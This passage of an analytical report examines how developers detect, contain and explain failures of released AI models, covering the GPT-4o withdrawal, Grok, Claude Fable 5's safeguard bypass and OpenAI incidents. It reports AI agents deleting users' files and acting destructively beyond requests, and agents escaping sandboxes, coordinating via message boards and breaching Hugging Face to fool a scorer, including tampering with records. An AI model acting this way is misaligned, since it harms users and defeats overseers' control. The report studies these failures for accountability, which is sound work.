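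A developer can largely avoid this problem by reading a random sample of conversations. If a fault affects 2% of conversations, a sample of 300 will contain six bad ones on average, and there is only a 0.2% chance that it will contain none. This is true whether the version has ten thousand users or a hundred million. The people reading the sample still have to recognise the bad answers.

### Users who object to losing a model

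OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025 to replace it with GPT-5, not in response to an incident. The reaction is still some of the best evidence of what withdrawing a model for safety would involve. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, describes a question-and-answer session with Altman that quickly filled with complaints. By Sunday 10 August, Altman had promised to bring the model back for paying users. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which he admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

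OpenAI therefore restored GPT-4o, which had scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test for sycophancy. If OpenAI had removed the model specifically because of sycophancy, it would have faced the same protests, probably from many of the same people.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. Lai also found that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a campaign about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the campaign's hashtag, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of how many users agreed.

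Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and concludes that a technically newer model does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, long enough for people to build habits around it. This sample also came from people using the campaign's hashtag.

Some researchers regard users' attachment to a model as a danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. If people like a model because it agrees with them, their protests are weak evidence that it is good for them. But a developer still has reason to consider those protests, because suddenly losing the model may hurt people who rely on it for support. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked for the option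 to choose the earlier model again.

OpenAI was more careful the second time it withdrew GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had since given newer models more warmth and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's popularity, because most people use ChatGPT free and could not choose it. Users protested again. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live podcast with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

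This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Two weeks' notice and a better replacement probably helped, but a developer that has to withdraw a dangerous model overnight can rarely offer either.

### Dependent businesses, older faults and competitors

When a developer withdraws a model, businesses lose its familiar tone and may also lose the version they tested their software with and wrote their prompts to suit. Lai quotes a post from someone who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check how deeply they had built AI models into their tools and how they would keep working without those models.

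Withdrawing a model does more damage the longer it has been in use. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Few customers could have come to depend on either by then. A developer that finds a fault after a year may have to either let it keep harming people or withdraw the model and break the products of thousands of businesses.

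Developers can soften this by withdrawing a model in stages. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to some older models for organisations adapting their work to new ones. OpenAI also told customers in January 2026 that nothing would change in the API "at this time". But according to Wu, it removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February and offered no fixed copy of the later GPT-4o available under that name. A business that had built on that version had to switch to another.

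Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order partly because of the scale of the disruption, arguing that a narrow way around the model's safeguards should not force a company to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government was worried about. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, because withdrawing one model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere the same day. But every developer can make this argument about its competitors, and if they all do, no model will be withdrawn.

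A rollback can avoid much of the disruption, but only if the earlier version is sound, and the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was not. In the invented service, if the earlier version showed the same fault in 1% of conversations, a completed rollback would still leave 10,000 bad conversations an hour. Staff might also stop looking for the cause once complaints had fallen. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of a model that hijacks computing power, the company keeps its earlier models switched off until it has checked whether they could do the same.

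Customers who lose a model may also move to a competitor and stay there. One GPT-4o user in Lai's collection wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", referring to Google's chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues worry that careful companies will bear the costs of withdrawing models while less careful ones gain customers, at least until a serious accident. They suggest developers could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. Such a fund would need strict rules, since a company that expects compensation for a recall has less reason to test its models thoroughly.

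### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot impose any of these corrections on an open-weight model, because the copies run on computers the developer does not control. The same is true of stolen copies of a closed model, which is one reason developers spend so much on protecting model weights.

The developer of an open-weight model can still remove the official download, publish a corrected version and warn people about the fault. It can supply a test that shows whether a copy is affected and a separate filter that businesses can add to their own products. It can also ask websites to stop distributing the faulty version. These measures work only if other people cooperate. A hospital will probably install the correction, but someone who values the model because of its fault will keep the old copy.

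O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2023 that cloud companies could help, because most large-scale AI services run on computers rented from them. These companies could identify who is running a dangerous model and cut off that customer. This could work against a large public chatbot, but not against someone running a small model on a home computer. Cloud companies would also need to know what their customers are running, which many customers would resist.

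Suppose businesses run a faulty open-weight model for the same million conversations an hour as the invented service, and 80% of that use moves to a corrected version. The remaining 20% still produces 4,000 bad conversations an hour, or another 1.68 million every 17 and a half days, with no set end date.

An open-weight model can also make other companies' models less safe. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of the pathogen instructions, the attackers develop their methods on another company's model, whose weights had leaked the week before. The owner of the leaked model can no longer stop them, so the company whose model is under attack has to shut it down.

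Open weights do have advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model far more closely and may find faults that its developer overlooked. Users can also keep a model that its developer withdraws. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who missed the model could have gone on using it, but so could anyone it was harming.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can reverse most of its decisions after launch, so it can treat the launch partly as a test. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to be confident beforehand that it can tolerate any remaining faults. Offering the model through its own service for a few months first can provide some of that confidence. This would expose faults that appear in ordinary use, but not those that emerge only when people retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

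## What do other failures of released models show?

Developers have tried most of these corrections on real products. The tables below compare seven cases: Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Bing Chat, image generation in Google's Gemini, two episodes with xAI's chatbot Grok, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first table shows what went wrong in each case and how the developer responded.

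| Case | What users met | Who noticed first | Correction | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts | Users | Microsoft took it offline | 16 hours after launch |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Hostile or lovelorn replies in long conversations | Users and journalists | A limit of five turns per conversation | 10 days after launch |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Historically absurd pictures, and refusals of harmless requests | Users | Google paused images of people | About three weeks after launch |
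| Grok, May 2025 | Remarks about South African politics in unrelated replies | Users | xAI reversed a change to the system prompt | About a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | Users, and xAI's staff the same day | xAI switched off the bot's replies and removed old instructions | 16 hours to switch off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Deleted files and databases | Users | New instructions and safer settings, then a check on deletions | 6 days to the first announced measures, about 6 weeks to the check |
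| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Sudden loss of the model, after researchers found a way round its safeguards | Researchers at Amazon | Suspension under a government order, then a new filter | Hours to suspend, 19 days to restore |

The second table covers the explanations. The moments in its middle column are judgements based on public accounts, and staff records might support earlier or later ones.

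| Case | The developer's explanation | Earliest plausible decision point | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | A coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked | Letting strangers influence what the bot posted in public | A short apology |
| Bing Chat | Long conversations confused the model | Opening the preview without a limit on length | Short updates |
| Gemini images | Tuning for variety went too far, and the model became too cautious | Choosing the test prompts | A short explanation |
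| Grok, May | Someone changed the prompt without permission | February 2025, after a similar change | A short statement |
| Grok, July | Old instructions made the bot echo extremist posts | Releasing the update without trying it on hostile threads | A statement with a timeline and the instructions at fault |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A mistake about the user's home folder, with protections off | March 2026, after users reported similar deletions | A brief explanation in July and an account of the fixes in August |
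| Claude Fable 5 | The bypass was minor and exposed no unique ability | Launching without an agreed way to rank bypasses | A long account of the suspension |

### Three early cases

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist messages. Microsoft took Tay offline and later said that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had missed this one.

Bing Chat was more useful, so Microsoft had more reason to keep it running. In February 2023 the chatbot became hostile towards some early users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. Microsoft found that very long conversations could confuse the model, so it limited each one to five turns. The limit contained the problem without repairing the model, but it also prevented long conversations that would have gone well.

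Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people because earlier image generators had often failed to. But Gemini also did this where it made no sense, so some of its pictures of German soldiers from 1943 showed Black and Asian people. Google paused the generation of images of people and left the rest of Gemini running. Testing a few historical prompts before launch would have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of including them.

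### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people in public on the social network X, so its mistakes are easy to see. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next evening xAI announced on X that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible.

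The explanation fits the facts, since a fault learned in training would be unlikely to appear overnight and vanish within a day. But xAI had known since February that one person could rewrite Grok's prompt. That month, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. xAI could then have added a technical block on prompt changes that lacked a second person's approval. This would have taken little work and would probably have prevented the May incident. The decision passes all four tests (information, authority, alternative and effect) more clearly than either of OpenAI's choices before the GPT-4o update.

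After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent changes without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock. Less than two months later, it had a worse incident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that passed instructions to the bot. The next day Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot's replies at about 3.13 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

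xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that the update had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. In a thread full of extremist posts, the bot therefore tended to join in. Engineers found the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing again, the method Anthropic later used on Claude Code's system prompt.

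xAI also said that the underlying language model was not at fault. This is only partly convincing. The instructions did trigger the behaviour, but a model with firmer training might have refused to praise Hitler anyway, so the training was at least a contributing factor.

The July incident also showed the limits of the prompt publishing and monitoring that xAI had promised in May. Outsiders could read the published prompt, and many blamed a line added days earlier that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line, but in its final explanation it blamed the separate old code. Publishing a prompt is less useful if other code can add instructions to it. xAI also said it had noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, hours before anyone switched the bot off. A duty lead with the power to disable replies without asking anyone could have shortened that delay.

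### GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files

OpenAI gave a limited group access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It made the model generally available on 9 July, after the US administration asked it to delay, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. The flagship version, Sol, can run commands on a user's computer through the coding agent Codex and has an "ultra" mode in which it hands parts of a job to other models.

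The first prominent complaint came the next day. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, was using ultra mode for a cleanup task when an agent assigned to review the work deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder. He stopped it partway through, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a live production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had run "destructive integration tests" on it unprompted.

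People usually have a chance to ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a coding agent can act on its own mistake before anyone notices, as eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* points out.

On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained what OpenAI had found in "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that the deletions happened most often in full access mode. That mode lets Codex run without the sandbox that limits what it can reach, and without auto-review, in which a second agent checks risky actions. The model tried to redefine $HOME, a shorthand for the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

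This kind of mistake is easy to make. Suppose the agent opens a terminal window, sets $HOME to a scratch folder and does its work there. It then opens a second window to clean up and deletes $HOME. Because the change applied only in the first window, this deletes the user's actual home folder, including their photographs and documents.

Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", and it may well explain what happened to Shumer. If Vaughan's account is right, it does not explain the lost database, and a check on $HOME would not have prevented that loss, because the model chose to do something destructive that nobody had asked for.

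#### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI had described this second kind of behaviour before the complaints began. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued coding tasks from the company's own staff. Researchers rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed a similar increase.

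In one case an employee had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others, shut down what they were running and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was partly responsible, and advised users to supervise long coding tasks. It also cautioned that results from its own staff did not directly measure safety for outside users.

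OpenAI had also removed the extra prompting it released with earlier models to stop them overwriting users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without this prompting so that the model could work more independently. In a test that planted a user's changes among the files, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at leaving those changes alone, but the two did equally well at finishing the task without overwriting anything.

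There were also earlier warnings. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous operation. In March, a user of its support forum reported losing more than 370 GB in full access mode, in a thread titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user had expected the agent to stay inside the project folder. Another user in the thread reported losing 700 GB with an earlier model. In October 2025, Tibo had described Codex deleting and re-creating files when it could not apply an edit, which can go wrong if something interrupts the agent between the two steps.

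#### Which choice mattered most?

It is unclear whether keeping the cautious prompting would have prevented the deletions. OpenAI recorded that it dropped the prompting, and the deletions soon followed, but the prompting was meant to protect a user's changes to files the agent was working on. It might not have stopped the agent from confusing two folders, and OpenAI has published no comparison of deletions with and without it.

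The better candidate is the decision to let Codex delete files in full access mode without first checking the target. Four months before the release, the forum reports described deletions far outside the project folder. OpenAI controlled the software that runs the agent's commands, so it could have added a check regardless of how the model behaved. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of each deletion command and dates the news to 20 August.

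Users had arguably chosen to switch the protections off, since Vaughan found that every reported deletion had happened in full access mode without a sandbox. But OpenAI had given them a reason to choose that mode. Until April, Codex users could either approve actions frequently or choose full access, which removed the interruptions "at the expense of oversight" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Auto-review gave them a third option, but it could protect only the people using it.

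Some users may have turned on full access by accident, since Renascence reports that OpenAI also removed a way to enter the mode unintentionally. Sottiaux did not blame users and wrote that Codex should not behave this way even with the protections off, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

The limited preview could easily have missed the deletions, which OpenAI called extremely rare. If a fault caused a deletion in one session in 100,000, a preview with 5,000 sessions would have only about a 5% chance of showing it even once, while a full release with a million sessions a day would produce about ten deletions on the first day. For a fault this rare and damaging, a safeguard in the software is more useful than a longer trial.

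#### Whether the correction worked

The first corrections mostly changed the instructions and settings around the model. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* lists an updated developer message (standing instructions for the agent), guidance towards safer permission settings, and further safeguards. By August OpenAI had also told Codex not to reuse system shorthands like $HOME and had added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. The accounts of the August measures are second-hand.

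If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI addressed both the slip and the tendency to overreach, though it is unclear how much the training helped. A user called lasertiger claims in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd* that the later GPT-6 Sol wrecked a server and cost more than $10,000. Nobody appears to have verified this, and a single complaint about a different model is weak evidence of whether the fixes worked.

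The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem "in the coming days". To establish whether earlier decisions could have prevented the deletions, a review would have to go beyond the $HOME mistake and cover who read the March complaints and why the check on deletions came only after July.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

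Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, including that of its own foreign employees. In a statement that day, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it chose to suspend the model for everyone.

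The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. It also quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, who hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible.

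Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, and its tests supported its claim that other models could already do the same. Several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

Anthropic had also set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It believed the researchers had got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Suppose, for example, that a filter scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (certainly an attack) and blocks everything above 30, although danger starts at about 70. Someone who gets a request scored at 40 past the filter has beaten it but gained little.

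If Anthropic's tests are sound, the results are good evidence that this bypass did little harm. They are weaker evidence that the order was unreasonable on 12 June, because officials did not yet have them. Anthropic needed about two weeks to review the report with the government and Amazon. On the first day, officials knew that someone had got round the safeguards on an extremely capable model, but they may not have known how far the method went.

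The government could have sent Anthropic the technical details with the order, which would have let the company start checking at once. It could also have asked for a few days of joint testing before imposing restrictions. It is unclear whether officials considered either option, since the fullest account comes from Anthropic, which lost business because of the order.

Anthropic itself could have acted earlier. When it launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that making any model completely resistant to such bypasses was probably impossible. It therefore had good reason to expect one soon and to agree with the government beforehand on how to judge it. It also had the opportunity, because the two had worked together on testing for nearly two years. An agreed procedure might have prevented the suspension, though officials could still have ignored the procedure.

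Anthropic has since proposed ranking bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the method. According to Anthropic, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. The ranking would be more persuasive if someone other than the developer did the scoring, since a company whose product could be suspended has a reason to give low scores.

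Anthropic's correction was a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, many programmers now put up with extra refusals for a small gain in safety, and perhaps mainly to get the model back.

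By contrast, Anthropic took only a day to stop hiding Fable 5's limits on AI research, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic had built the limits deliberately, so nobody had to diagnose the cause.

### Which patterns hold up?

In all seven cases, outsiders were among the first to notice the problem. They were also among the first to notice the flattery in GPT-4o and the faults in Claude that Anthropic began investigating after users complained. Developers should therefore make it easy for users to report problems and make sure that someone who can act reads the reports. The Codex forum thread shows that a warning can appear on a company's own forum and the company can still release its next model without an adequate safeguard.

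Small configuration changes caused large effects only in the two Grok cases. There, a few lines of text changed a bot's public behaviour within hours, but both cases come from one company. The Gemini fault came from tuning, and the bypass of Fable 5 required no change by Anthropic.

The clearest cases of a specific warning before the harm are GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok in May, where the developer had seen a similar failure months before. Microsoft's admission that it overlooked the attack on Tay suggests that it had no such warning, and a reviewer who insisted on finding one that was ignored might invent it.

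To contain the harm, developers in five of the seven cases removed the whole product, its public replies, its images of people or its longer conversations. This was usually much faster than finding the cause. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available and changed the settings around it, which was reasonable for a fault that affected few people and occurred mostly in one mode. It could have gone further by making auto-review compulsory in full access mode until the check on deletions was ready. That would have slowed some users for a few weeks.

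### Cases that never become public

These seven cases became known because many people saw them or because the harm was dramatic, so they are not a fair sample of failures. Tay and Grok posted in public, where anyone could take a screenshot. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice in private conversations could hurt more people without anyone writing about it.

This most affects the pattern that outsiders notice faults first. Suppose a company has 100 faults in its released models. Its staff find 80 and fix them quietly, outsiders find the other 20, and journalists report five of those. Someone who studies only those five will conclude that outsiders always notice first, although staff found 80 of the 100. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and the case became public only because the company had already planned a launch and chose to explain why it was cancelled.

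Counting reports can mislead too. The AI Incident Database lists four articles about Shumer's files, but the story began with his own post, so they are not independent confirmations. OpenAI's admission that it had found such deletions is much better evidence. The AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor describes the deletions as affecting "users globally", while OpenAI spoke of a handful of reports. Neither gives a rate, and some people who lost files may never have told OpenAI.

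Companies also wrote most of the explanations. They have the logs, so outsiders can rarely check what they say, and each explanation in the second table suits the company that gave it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and then old code, OpenAI blamed an honest mistake, and Anthropic blamed a bypass that it considered trivial. These explanations may all be true, but a company can accurately describe the last thing that went wrong and leave out the earlier choice that allowed it. xAI did this in May 2025, when it described the unauthorised change without mentioning the one in February.

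## Who investigates an incident, and who must be told?

Outsiders can check a developer's explanation only if they can see its records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outside researchers see some of its records, and the two groups published separate reviews on the same day. OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not released them as a product. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available that same week, but the test left out the safeguards that customers' versions have.

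### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. Instead, agents left one another messages on a shared service that supplied them with software, and used the same service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). It said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

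### Two reviews of the same event

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out the outside investigation and published it as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own review is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

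| | OpenAI's review | The METR and Redwood investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's own logs, staff and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, the contents of the main message board and talks with nine researchers |
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence quoted | A dated list of technical events | Agents' messages and up to 30 excerpts from their raw reasoning |
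| Causes named | Training that rewarded cheating, tasks that may have been impossible, agents influencing one another, missing safeguards | Impossible tasks, and a mistaken belief about how the test was scored |
| Missed chances | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Outside its scope |
| Main limits | The company was judging its own conduct | OpenAI limited the questions and could remove non-public information |

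The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They had taken a recurring label in the messages for a phase of a project. With the fuller set, they learned on the last visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

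With the fuller set, Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete their evidence was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt estimated, in a 2026 summary with the same title, that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent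 description, and the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not notice the AI readers lying, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

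*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access. A commenter under the report on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. That goes too far, because the investigators published several findings awkward for OpenAI, including how many agents took part and how hard they tried to tamper with their own records.

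### Different accounts of the cause

OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published with its technical report, describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they had read about ExploitGym online and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

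The agents were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI acknowledges this too, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them and are trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

Both reviews treat unsolvable tasks as a contributing factor. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than unsolvable.

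Only OpenAI examined how training had produced the behaviour. It found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. This is a plausible cause, but outsiders have not checked it. OpenAI had excluded the question from the METR and Redwood team's work. The team also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

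### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI describes three of them in its technical report:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
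- **5 July.** The service had failed the night before under the agents' activity. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of 8 July, by the clock OpenAI uses in its timeline.

The advice of 27 June passes the test of information because the responders knew what the agents were doing. Stopping the run was an obvious alternative, but it might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from later runs. The repairs OpenAI made on 5 and 6 July failed to contain those runs, and repairs made a week earlier might also have failed.

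The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the better candidate. OpenAI knew that agents had just taken over part of its research systems, and it would have lost some test results by waiting. A longer pause would have prevented an intrusion on those dates, but it would have had a lasting effect only if staff had used it to find out how the agents were working together.

OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May, so the company had information that the people with authority to act on it lacked. A reviewer would want to know who decided where to send the May and June findings.

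OpenAI published two documents that day. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have". Neither gives the role of the person who approved the restart. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The first complaint is a little unfair, since OpenAI quotes the models' reasoning in the blog post. Leaving out the employees' reasoning is more serious, because only that could explain why the run continued in June.

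The outside investigators' agreement excluded any assessment of how well the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation worked, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who could have prevented the intrusion.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, so we should expect them to do well on it. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood reported on three weeks they had spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR says they found several new weaknesses.

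### The wiki and the Australian portal

Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. OpenAI took much longer to disclose two other cases.

Starting on 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where they swapped answers to timed research tasks. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts. On 21 June someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later, according to SiliconANGLE.

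That was 76 days after the visits from OpenAI's network. They suggest someone at the company knew by then, but not that its leaders did. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the leadership had known for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with Hugging Face. A spokesperson denied OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

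OpenAI had classed the wiki activity as a research matter, and it seems to have done little harm beyond wasting a moderator's time. But if OpenAI had announced it in late June, other companies would have learned, more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents were using outside websites to coordinate. OpenAI's own responders might also have taken the message board more seriously on 5 July.

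In the other case, OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed an Australian government portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. A government can't check what an intruder saw or change its passwords until it knows about the intrusion, so it needs to hear quickly, even if the developer is still working out what happened.

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment later in September and has since set itself voluntary targets for disclosure. These are better than no standard, but OpenAI faces no legal penalty for missing them. It could make the targets binding by adding them to the safety framework that California requires it to publish and follow.

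### What the laws require

Reporting laws cover only some AI incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary code of practice sets out how providers who sign it can comply.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
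|---|---|---|---|
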